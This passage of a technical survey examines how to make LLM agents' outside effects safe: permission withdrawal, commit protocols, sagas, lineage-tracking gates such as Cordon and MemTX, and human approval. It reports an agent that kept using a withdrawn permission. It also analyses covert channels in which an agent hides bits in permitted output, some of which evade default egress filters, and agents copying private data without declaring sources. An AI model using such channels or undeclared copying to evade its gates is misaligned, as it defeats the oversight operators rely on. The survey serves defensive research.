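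The share of 112 out of 225, about 50%, reflects how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways. As Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't estimate how often withdrawals fail in practice. For the same reason, the 60 repetitions confirm one mechanism and aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence.

A smaller experiment used a live agent, which could react to a refusal by trying something else. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and attempted ten tasks twice in each condition. The researchers withdrew its permission after its first tool call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls across the 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, 344 calls got through and produced 145 effects across 16 of the 20 runs. In the other four runs, the agent either stopped before making another call (two runs) or made calls that changed nothing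 (two runs).

The experiment tested one model on ten tasks on a single computer, and the agent completed its task, by the benchmark's own check, in only 4 of the 60 runs across all conditions. The experiment shows that an ordinary agent will keep using a permission its operator believes is gone, but it doesn't measure how often this happens elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a finished withdrawal. For a permission e and an observation period W,

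Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ ⋀ over g in G(e) of [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)].

C0 means that the issuer has recorded the withdrawal. For every gateway g that might accept the permission, C4 means that g has put the withdrawal into force, and C5 means that no effect came through g during the period. C1 to C3 cover sending and storing the notice, and the experiment shows that they can all succeed while the permission still works. The definition also depends on a complete inventory of gateways, G(e). If the operator has forgotten one, the verdict doesn't apply to it.

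Silverlock's design waits for something like C4 before it shows the model sensitive data. AID-Guard checks one central record at each stage and stops if the record is unavailable. This prevents stale copies, but a typical request took 6.8 seconds in the unoptimised prototype, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. The repeated checks and writes to disk accounted for most of the difference.

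### How to test a list

An operator can list every credential, tool and route an agent has, but not everything that the services behind them may do. Somebody added each credential, tool and route, or it came with a product, so finding them all takes work but the list is finite. The services can change without the operator doing anything. For example, a calendar company could add a feature that sends guests a text message as well as an email, which would give the agent's existing key a new effect.

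An organisation that wants to protect its own records can also work backwards from the effect. A hotel can list every account, program and console able to write to its booking database, then remove or gate each one, without having to predict what any agent will try. Schrock's condition for claiming complete mediation relies on this kind of control over the receiving system, which the hotel has but the booking agent's operator doesn't.

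For a particular deployment, the most direct test compares what happened with what the gate released. Let E be the effects that turn up at the receiving services during the test, and L the effects in the gate's log. The operator should find that

E \ L = ∅,

meaning that no effect occurred without a matching release. A single effect outside the log proves that the list or its enforcement is incomplete.

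The test program needs everything the agent has, including its files, tools and network access. The counts in E must come from the services, as in the revocation study, because a gate can't log an effect that bypassed it. It's also worth leaving one bypass open on purpose, like the separate program that Tong and colleagues ran, to check that the test detects it.

Two teams searching separately can estimate how many paths both have missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 30 paths, the other finds 28, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 28 / 24 = 35. The teams have found 34 between them, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. It will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same paths, such as the calendar invitation.

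With a test traveller and a few test guests, the operator would discover the invitations, because they'd arrive in mailboxes she controls. But none of her recorders would register that the calendar company also passes guest lists to an advertising partner, so she has to rely on the company's contract or keep the guests' names out of the calendar.

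## Can outside services take part in a commit?

An operator who has found every way an agent can cause an effect still depends on the companies that run the outside services. The gate can hold the booking agent's requests until it has checked the whole task, but only the airline can guarantee that the seat will still be available when the gate releases them. Outside services can provide this guarantee if their owners build them to, but most don't. Operators therefore use substitutes with weaker guarantees.

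### What a service has to offer

To take part in two-phase commit, the airline would have to set a seat aside, promise to complete the booking and keep that promise until the decision arrives, however long that takes. That is a bad deal for the airline, because a customer who prepared 200 bookings and then disappeared could block every seat on a plane without buying a ticket. The wait is easier to accept within a company that runs both the coordinator and the databases, because it can repair whichever one fails.

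Mail servers have no prepare step. A server either rejects a message or accepts responsibility for delivering it, and it normally starts delivering straight away. Acceptance doesn't guarantee delivery, because the recipient's server may refuse the message later. For email to join a commit, both servers would have to hold the message where the recipient can't see it and vote on whether to commit.

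Most web interfaces work similarly. A request takes effect when the service processes it, and the service then replies with what happened. Mohammadi and colleagues list web interfaces, mail servers and file-system calls among the endpoints that generally lack a commit protocol.

### When a call gets no answer

The gate sends the airline a booking request, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. Either the request got lost and there is no booking, or the airline booked the seat and the reply got lost. The gate can't determine which happened, because its record is the same in both cases.

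This is related to the two generals problem, which Gray described in his 1978 notes. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack until he knows the message has arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement, but she doesn't know whether it has arrived.

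Sending more messages can't guarantee a joint attack. If some exchange of messages could, there would be a shortest one that did. The enemy might capture its last messenger, so the plan would have to work without that message. The generals could then leave the message out, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

The gate has an easier problem because it doesn't have to act at the same moment as the airline. If the gate keeps asking, the airline keeps answering, and some messages get through, the gate will eventually get an answer, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long that will take. Two-phase commit has the same limitation and handles it by letting participants wait indefinitely.

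A traveller waiting for her itinerary does have a deadline. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, work out what can go wrong if the gate acts before it knows the outcome:

- If it sends the request again, the traveller may get two tickets.
- If it assumes success, it may confirm a trip that has no flight.
- If it issues a refund, it may refund a payment that never happened.
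- If it abandons the trip without cancelling, the traveller may be left with a ticket she can't use.

Databases that take part in a commit can resolve this kind of doubt because they run a recovery protocol after a failure, but an airline runs no such protocol with the gate. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the outcome stays unknown until the service provides a way to find out, such as a status query. A refund function that first checks whether the payment exists would also help, because the gate could call it safely without knowing whether the payment went through.

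### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the gate resend a request until it gets an answer, without risking a second booking. The gate chooses the key, saves it and sends it with the request. The airline stores the key with the booking, and if the same key arrives again, the airline returns the original booking number.

The key guarantees at most one booking for as long as the airline stores it. The airline also has to return the original result in response to repeated requests. If it silently discards repeats, the traveller won't get a second ticket, but the gate still can't determine whether she has the first.

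Agents can defeat the key by accident. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes how an agent restored from a saved checkpoint can reword its request slightly, so that the service treats it as new. The gate should therefore save the original request with its key and resend both unchanged.

A key covers only one request. It can prevent a second flight booking, but it can't make the flight depend on the hotel.

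### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with database transactions that ran for so long that their locks held up everyone else. They proposed splitting such a transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits immediately, and giving each step that might need undoing a compensation C. The system then carries out one of two sequences:

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ, or T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁ for some j < n.

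For the booking agent, the steps are to book the flight, the hotel and the car, then send the email. If the car company refuses, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline doesn't have to wait for anyone or know about the rest of the trip. It only needs an ordinary cancellation function, so sagas work with many existing services.

The guarantee covers which steps run, but it doesn't restore the world to how it was. It also assumes that every compensation eventually succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a 1,500-euro budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid 900 euros for a trip she isn't taking.

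A saga can include only one effect that has no compensation, and that effect must come last. The booking agent sends its email after the three reservations, so no later step can fail and require the system to take the email back.

### Try-confirm-cancel

Try-confirm-cancel is closer to two-phase commit. Each service offers a "try" operation that places a temporary hold, a "confirm" operation that makes it final and a "cancel" operation that releases it. Pardon and Pautasso adapted the pattern to web services in *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (2014).

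The booking agent would place holds on a seat, a room and a car. If one company refused, the gate would cancel the other holds or let them expire, and the traveller would owe nothing. If all three accepted, the gate would check the task and confirm each booking. The airline's risk is limited because it gets the seat back when the hold expires, even if the gate never contacts it again.

The expiry time also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the hotel holds a room until 12:10. The gate confirms the flight at 12:05, then loses its connection until 12:15. By then the hold has expired, so the traveller has a flight but no room. Under two-phase commit, the hotel would have kept holding the room until it heard from the gate.

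The method guarantees all three bookings or none only if each confirmation arrives before its hold expires. The gate can make this more likely by confirming only when every hold has plenty of time left. If outages rarely last more than a minute, ten minutes is probably enough.

### When only some effects go out

None of these substitutes helps when a task ends with several effects that nobody can hold or undo. For example, the booking agent might have to email the traveller, her employer and a conference host. The gate releases the messages one at a time and stops at the first failure.

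Let k be the number of messages and p the chance that each one fails, independently of the others. No message goes out if the first one fails, which has probability p. All of them go out with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that some but not all go out is therefore

1 − p − (1 − p)ᵏ = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and k = 3, this is 0.99 − 0.9703, or about 2%. With ten messages it is about 8.6%.

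Retries reduce p. If each attempt fails 10% of the time and the gate makes four attempts, p falls to 0.0001, and the chance of a partial release with three messages falls to about 0.02%. But this works only for temporary faults, and a closed mailbox will reject all four attempts. The gate also needs something like an idempotency key to prevent duplicates, because an attempt that seems to have failed may have delivered the message.

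The sending order matters if some messages are more likely to fail than others. If the conference host's address has a 3% chance of failing and the other two always work, sending to the host last gives a 3% chance of a partial release. Sending to the host first reduces that chance to zero, because a failure there stops the gate before anything has gone out.

Trofimov and Novikov point out that the gate has no good way to finish after a partial release. If it commits, the task lacks an effect it needed, and if it aborts, the messages already sent are not undone.

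### How Atomix performed with injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with older methods on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents built on GPT-4.1 handled retail orders while the test program made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before they did anything, and others took effect but returned an error. The program also delivered some requests twice, delayed some past their time limit and made some compensations fail. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task with no duplicates or leftover effects.

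| Method | No faults | 10% fault rate | 30% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the agent's saved state and run again | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| Atomix without its frontier check | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| Optimistic checking: reject writes based on old data | 60% | 23% | 7% |
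| No transaction | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Each figure with faults comes from 30 runs and each figure without faults from only ten. These small samples probably explain why Atomix seems to improve when faults are added. Atomix and checkpoint replay were statistically tied at the 30% fault rate, where Atomix succeeded in 17 runs and checkpoint replay in 16. They were also tied in a larger test at the 10% fault rate, where Atomix succeeded in 59% of its 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 54% of its 114.

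The methods' success rates differed most when calls took effect but returned an error. In tests with only this fault, injected at a 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs, checkpoint replay in 57%, sagas in 43% and try-confirm-cancel in 20%. In tests with only duplicate deliveries, agents with no transaction did best, at 73%, compared with 67% for Atomix.

Real outages often make several calls in a row fail, so the researchers also injected faults in bursts of three. Atomix then succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 60% for agents with no transaction. The large gap in the table therefore depends partly on faults being spread evenly through a task.

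The researchers ran smaller tests on ten tasks in WebArena, which simulates websites, and seven in OSWorld, which uses a desktop computer. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 57% of WebArena runs and checkpoint replay in 53%. Both succeeded in 37% of OSWorld runs. Locks with a log and rollback succeeded in 48% of WebArena runs and 32% of OSWorld runs, much better than on τ-bench.

### Emails that should never have gone out

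Checkpoint replay did much worse when the task included an email. In this test, the system was supposed to abandon the task, so it should not have sent the email. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of five reasons to abandon the task, including a failed tool, a timeout and a plan based on old data.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, set up for email | 0 |
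| Locks with a log and rollback, set up for email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email put in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transaction | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks, so Atomix didn't avoid leaks by blocking every email. Zero leaks out of 500 is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.7%. Checkpoint replay leaked because repeating a task can send its email again, and sagas leaked because no compensating action can unsend an email.

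The 300 leaks from a wrong label are a bigger concern for an operator. In a separate test of labelling mistakes, a wrong class caused 17 leaks in 200 trials, and a missing compensation caused 35. Listing too few of the resources a tool touches led to 66 conflicting updates in 200 trials, while listing too many caused no errors.

Agents that explore several plans at once can send far more invalid messages. In each of 200 trials, an agent prepared 16 plans and chose one. The saga version sent an email for each of the 15 rejected plans, or 3,000 in total, while Atomix sent none.

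### Contention, overhead and integration

In another test, agents worked on the same order at the same time, with some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Four agents working without a transaction made about five conflicting updates per run. Locking the order only during each call barely helped. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs.

Locking the order for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds. A single lock for all orders made agents wait even when working on different orders, and with 64 agents the wait reached 2.4 seconds per task. Atomix's agents didn't wait in these tests, which used a fixed pause in place of the model's thinking time.

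A combined test included four agents, two contested orders, injected faults and an irreversible confirmation. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs ended cleanly, compared with 63% for try-confirm-cancel and 62% for both optimistic checking and whole-task locks. These differences aren't statistically significant, so the older methods did about as well as Atomix. In a version with a live model and a 10% fault rate, 93% of try-confirm-cancel's runs ended cleanly, compared with 90% of Atomix's. Atomix's agents did wait this time, for 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for agents using whole-task locks.

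Mohammadi and colleagues therefore argue for Atomix partly because it adds little delay and requires less code. It added about 7 microseconds to each step, which is negligible when a tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds. Each tool needed about 17 lines of code to describe its effects, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks with a log. Try-confirm-cancel would also require a real airline to offer holds.

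These results come from a single-process prototype of Atomix, and the researchers chose fault rates to stress it, not to match real services. They compared it with their own simple versions of competing methods, not with commercial products. In 200 crash trials, no effect happened twice, but in the 100 trials where the crash came before the effect, the effect never happened. Running Atomix across several machines would require shared markers and a replicated log, which the prototype doesn't have.

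### Eight ways a workflow can go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov also catalogue what can go wrong when every tool works as designed. They write each workflow as a history that separates what happened in the world from the information the agent's system had about it. They look for patterns in which outside effects are inconsistent with the workflow's outcome, and work out what would prevent each one.

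| Anomaly | Example in the booking task | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A repeated request buys a second ticket | A service that recognises repeats |
| Missing effect | The gate assumes the hotel accepted, but there is no room | A reliable status answer, and a prepare step if several effects must succeed together |
| Orphaned compensation | The gate refunds a payment that never happened | Checking the outcome before refunding |
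| Residue | The traveller cancels the trip but is left with a non-refundable ticket | A hold, or a cancellation that works |
| Premature effect | The email goes out, and then the car company refuses | A price quote or hold before the final step |
| Contaminated plan | The email for the chosen trip names a room that a rejected plan had reserved | A record of which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same booking, and the result depends on who is faster | A service or mediator that puts the changes in order |
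| Phantom compensation | A colleague books the same flight, and then the trip is cancelled | Control over who learns of the booking before it is final |

The first three anomalies come from not knowing an outcome, the next three from the structure of a single workflow, and the last two from contact with other agents or people. The catalogue excludes planning mistakes (such as booking the wrong city), security violations and wrongly labelled tools. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim it's complete, and leave formal proofs to future work.

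Judging by their stated abilities, none of six current systems, including Atomix and Cordon, covers all eight anomalies in the catalogue. Better software on the operator's side can't fill every gap. For example, if two agents have sent a hotel conflicting instructions that nobody can undo, there is no general repair. Somebody would have had to put the instructions in order before the agents sent them.

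Trofimov and Novikov also examined how services describe their tools to agents. MCP, the common format for connecting agents to tools, lets a service mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world. In July 2026 the researchers contacted all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry. About half returned lists of tools, with 98,291 tools in total.

Services filled in at least one of the four fields for 74% of the tools. But one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every field for all of them. Without that publisher, the figure falls to 53%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labeled as able to do something destructive.

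Even a fully labelled tool doesn't give a gate what it needs for a commit. The "safe to repeat" label doesn't supply an idempotency key, and none of the four fields describes a hold, a status query or a compensation. A newer MCP feature returns an identifier that the agent can use to check on a long-running task. But the reply containing the identifier can also get lost, and the gate then has the same problem at an earlier step.

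The census covers only what services declare. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, and some services may recognise repeated requests without declaring that they do. A gate can rely on this undeclared protection only if somebody has studied that service separately.

### Working out the way back before acting

When a service offers no hold, the gate can at least check for a way to undo an action before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate. An expert writes rules for undoing each tool's effects, and the gate searches them for a recovery path before each change.

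The gate scores each step of the path from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores w, the expert's confidence in the rule. A compensation with a cost, such as a cancellation fee, scores w(1 − l), where l is the loss. Irreversible effects score 0. The whole path gets the score of its weakest step,

φ(path) = min φ(step),

and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. If a hotel cancellation has w = 0.95 and l = 0.1, it scores 0.855 and passes. Adding a confirmation email brings the whole path down to 0.

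Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and task type. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, the score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had often blocked returns and exchanges that the customers may have wanted.

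The recovery paths may not explain the airline gains either. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept only the rules for exact undoing. The airline tools had no such rules, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when the gate stops it from changing bookings.

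POLAR also doesn't test whether a recovery path works. It may find the rule "cancel the hotel", but the hotel can still refuse. Kang and colleagues call the path a hypothesis that people can inspect, and they note that the task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

Few studies of agents that keep state between tasks address recovery. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The count of 27 is approximate, since two reviewers who checked 236 works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as including rollback. It also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect, which is the rarest of the three. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

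### Holds and status queries

The booking agent could get most of the benefit of two-phase commit if services offered temporary holds and reliable status queries. A booking would then go like this:

1. The gate chooses an identifier for each reservation and saves it.
2. It asks for holds on the flight, the hotel and the car, and receives the final prices.
3. It checks the whole task, including the total cost.
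4. If the task passes and the holds have enough time left, it confirms all three.
5. If a confirmation gets no answer, it asks the service what happened to that identifier.
6. It sends the email once all three services report a confirmed booking.

The gate has to choose the identifiers itself, because if the airline issued them, the gate would not receive one when the reply was lost. The airline's answer to a status query also has to be final. If the airline answers "no such booking" while the original request is still on its way, the booking may be made afterwards. The airline must therefore let the gate close an identifier, after which the airline refuses any request that carries it.

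No airline would have to hold a seat indefinitely, and the gate could enforce the 1,500-euro budget because it would have both prices before buying anything. If a long outage interrupted the confirmations, a hold could still expire and leave the trip half-booked. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the same bookings with realistic outages, with and without holds and status queries, and counting the half-booked trips. They could also measure how many services already qualify by sending test requests twice, dropping replies and letting holds expire.

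If half-booked trips turned out to be very rare, operators could use staged commit for bookings without asking companies to adopt two-phase commit. Email would still have no hold step, so the gate would have to send it last. In a task with two emails, one could still go out without the other.

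## Can the gate tell which effects to release?

A gate that covers every path and holds back every effect still has to decide which effects to release. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as GitHub's cap on pull requests. In other cases, the decision depends on where a message's contents came from, which may not be clear from the message itself.

### Tracing where a message came from

In the outage example from Chen and colleagues, an agent posts a summary of a log to a Slack channel, and the log contains an access key. If the summary quotes the key, a filter on outgoing messages can probably catch it, because access keys have recognisable formats. But suppose the log also names a customer whose payments failed, and the summary says "the outage affected our largest customer in Denmark". That sentence, which contains no key or name, would be harmless if the agent had copied it from the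 company's public status page, but a leak if it came from the confidential log. The text is identical either way, so a filter that checks only the message must release both or block both.

Cordon also checks lineage, the record of which earlier inputs and results influenced an action. Whenever a tool returns something, Cordon gives the result an identifier. If a later step summarises that result, passes it to a command or uses it in a message, Cordon records a link. The outage example produces this path:

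log → summary → Slack message.

Let s ⇝ e mean that a path leads from the result s to the outgoing effect e. The rule for secrets is then

release(e) ⇒ for every secret s with s ⇝ e, the destination of e may receive s.

The agent can't change the path by rewording the summary. A similar rule stops untrusted inputs, such as a stranger's web page, from justifying a change to sensitive settings unless the operator's policy allows it.

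The hard part is recording what happens inside the model. An operating system can track the copy when a program copies a file, but nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced a sentence that a model wrote after reading ten of them. A cautious system can link the sentence to everything the model has read, but then every message the agent sends after opening the log counts as secret, even "I'm looking into it". Linking only the sources that the agent declares causes fewer false alarms, but it misses any source the agent leaves out.

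### Cordon's experiment

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of harm. The harms were writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret from earlier in the session, using a command to send out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. The agents' jobs ranged from coding to customer support.

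Unprotected agents carried out the harmful effect in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while adapters imitating existing defences stopped it in time in only 14.

In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout fault runs a helper command that also changes a file controlling remote access to the machine. The agent's request doesn't mention that file, so a check on the request alone misses the change. Cordon runs the command on its shadow copy, finds the altered file and blocks the change. In another workflow, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder, so an ordinary sandbox lets it run. Cordon counts the files the command would delete and aborts because there are too many. In both cases, Cordon succeeded mainly because it could examine a command's results before making them permanent. Doing this doesn't require tracing what influenced the model.

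The researchers also measured what the protection costs:

| Setting | Mean time per workflow | Model calls, total | Tokens, total | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, all requests approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, all requests refused | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Cordon, some approved | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

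These times include waiting for approval. Without the waits, workflows under Cordon took 24.6% to 27.9% less time than unprotected ones. The largest savings came from workflows in which Cordon cut off a long harmful run, so the savings are no reason to expect ordinary tasks to get faster.

Cordon also restored the files completely in all 15 trials of five scripted failures, and the task could resume every time. Two standard commands in Git, the program developers commonly use to track versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never resume. When a cleanup command was added, the task could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. Full recovery took Cordon about 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git.

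Cordon did not measurably reduce agents' success on ordinary tasks. Agents completed 90.0% of a set of τ-bench's customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers attribute to measurement variance. Agents also completed every task in a set from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, both with and without Cordon.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows, wrote the adapters that stood in for rival defences, and used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in one commercial agent product. All 45 workflows were harmful, so a gate that blocked everything would also have scored 45. That gate would have failed the ordinary tasks, but those tasks don't focus on difficult cases, such as an agent that reads a log containing a key and then posts a harmless summary.

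Cordon sometimes intercepts an action but leaves a person to decide whether to release it. It requested approval 45 times when the test was set to approve every request, so the result can depend on whether the person decides correctly.

### Acting on information that hasn't settled

An action can have a clean lineage and still rest on a mistake. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a memory. In its example, a support agent looks up order 841 and records that it qualifies for a refund. If the lookup was wrong and another agent relies on the record, the company pays a refund it doesn't owe. A rule against leaking secrets would allow this payment because no secret has leaked.

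MemTX treats each new record as tentative until it passes these checks:

- The agent writing the record is confident enough in it, or the source is highly trusted.
- The record applies at the current time.
- It doesn't conflict with a newer record or one from a more authoritative source.
- Nobody is withdrawing any of the records it was derived from.

The gate blocks irreversible calls while a tentative record is waiting for a decision, even if the agent making the call wrote that record. The refund therefore has to wait until the eligibility record passes or the agent drops it. If a record turns out to be wrong after it has passed, MemTX withdraws the beliefs derived from it and logs any refund already paid as an effect it can't reverse.

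A stricter setting for tasks with outside effects also requires the memory to contain at least one record that has passed every check in such a task. But that record doesn't have to concern the refund. A verified delivery address would satisfy the requirement, so the setting doesn't ensure that the action relies on verified information.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods with five models on 90 cases. Sixty were traps and 30 were legitimate tasks, so a method couldn't do well by refusing everything. MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and came first with four of the five. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it was statistically tied with a modified version of Cordon. All the methods allowed 91% to 98% of legitimate actions. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX made no wrong refunds with any model, while the other methods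 made wrong refunds in 12.5% to 50% of cases.

These results come from the weaker rule. The researchers also applied the stricter setting to every task, starting with memories in which no record had yet qualified. On 56 harder cases, the success rate then fell by about 30 percentage points with most of the models. Once the existing records had qualified, the stricter setting barely lowered the success rate.

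The unmodified version of Cordon succeeded in 58% to 67% of the 90 cases. This doesn't refute the perfect score, because Li and colleagues wrote that version themselves and tested it on memory faults that Cordon wasn't designed to handle. But it suggests that one team's test suite is a poor guide to how a gate handles problems the suite leaves out.

The most worrying result came from a group of the harder cases in which an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every method failed all of these cases with all five models. MemTX can block the summary if the agent declares the private record as its source, but agents sometimes copied the information without declaring it. The outage agent's Slack message would have the same problem under any gate that relies on declared sources. Li and colleagues leave open how to make the record of sources follow the content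 until the agent acts.

### Approvals that go stale before release

Information can also be correct when the agent reads it and wrong by the time the gate releases the effect. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. While the agent is preparing the order, the manager may withdraw the approval, or the issuer may revoke the certificate. Comparing the certificate file with the agent's copy won't reveal a revocation, because the file hasn't changed.

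Checking everything again just before release leaves a smaller gap, since something may change between the check and the release. He and Yu propose a condition called cognitive serializability to close it. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values the agent received, and xᵢ(s) the value of input i at time s. The system may commit the order only if there is a moment s at which

xᵢ(s) = xᵢ for every i,

and it must keep all these values from changing until the database has permanently saved the order.

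The strict condition rejects an order even if the change makes no difference to it. He and Yu therefore offer a looser version, which tests the order against current values:

Φ(order, x₁(s), …, xₙ(s)) = true.

Φ is a rule that the operator has registered in advance for that type of order. Suppose an agent wants to order 60 units when the company has already committed to 20 and its limit is 100. If the commitment rises to 30 before release, the strict version rejects the order because an input has changed, while the looser version allows it because the new total, 90, is still within the limit.

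He and Yu ran 28 scenarios 100 times each on a prototype and report that it handled every run as specified. Ordinary database protection alone let through 41.2% of the problems the researchers introduced. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. When inputs changed during 20% of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1% of them and the looser version 92.8%.

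One of the 28 scenarios appears to be wrong, though. The existing commitment rises to 45 and the limit falls to 80, so an order of 60 would bring the total to 105, and the gate should have rejected it. The paper reports that the looser version correctly allowed the order because 60 + 45 ≤ 80. This may be a misprint, but it weakens the claim that the prototype never allowed an invalid change.

The method also needs cooperation from outside the database. A database can lock its own records, but the certificate's issuer would have to promise not to revoke it until the order is saved. If the order is then emailed to the supplier, the email leaves after the database has committed, and the approval could lapse in between. The agents that He and Yu simulated took only about 1.4 seconds to reason. Over a task that lasts hours, more of the inputs would change, and the strict version would reject more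 of the work.

### Information in permitted output

An agent can also reveal information through its choice among outputs that the rules permit. Suppose a documentation agent may open up to three pull requests per run, each with one of 16 labels and no free text. Counting a run with no pull requests, the number of possible outputs is

1 + 16 + 16² + 16³ = 4,369.

If we ignore timing, the agent can therefore convey at most log₂ 4,369 ≈ 12 bits per run. At that rate, it would need 11 runs to reveal a 128-bit key. If the rules also allowed 1,000 characters of free text from a 64-symbol alphabet, the text alone could carry 1,000 × log₂ 64 = 6,000 bits, enough for 46 such keys in one run.

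The gate can reduce the 12 bits to just under 10 by always releasing the pull requests in alphabetical order of their labels. Then only the number of pull requests with each label can vary, which leaves 969 combinations.

Even so, as Schroeder de Witt pointed out, a leak small enough to stay within the limit can be harmful. With 4,369 possible outputs, a single run could identify any one of a company's 4,000 employees, such as the person who reported a fraud.

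Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, measured how much hidden information survives when a gate cleans up outgoing messages. Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in ordinary-looking output, along with matching programs that try to recover them. If X is the hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the information that gets through is

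I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers all four combinations of X and Y. This equals 1 bit if the receiver always recovers the bit correctly and 0 if it can only guess.

On text, the gate's default settings reduced hidden information by an average of 60.2%, and turning on every protection reduced it by 100%. The default settings mostly make changes that a reader wouldn't notice. They left four hiding methods fully working, although the gate flagged every attempt. The stronger settings reword sentences and delay messages, which could be a nuisance for anyone sending code or holding a conversation. For one method that uses images, the default settings could only limit the leak to 3 bits per image, because removing it completely would ruin the pictures.

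The 60.2% average depends on which hiding methods Metere included, and adding more that the default settings ignore would lower it. Even the 100% applies only to the methods tested, which Metere chose while working for a software company, Enclawed. The gate is also meant to preserve each message's meaning, so it can't remove information that the meaning carries. In the pull request example, changing a label would change what the agent is proposing. Metere accepts that an agent can always convey at least one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

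### What people catch

A gate can refer uncertain cases to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

Tests with known dangerous commands better show what people miss. Hyrax's *claude code auto mode default august 14*, a report on Anthropic's figures, says that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". A classifier, which automatically judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These are Anthropic's own results, and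 it was arguing for using the classifier by default.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request didn't tell the user enough to decide. A user who approves a setup script, for example, may not know what the script will do to their files.

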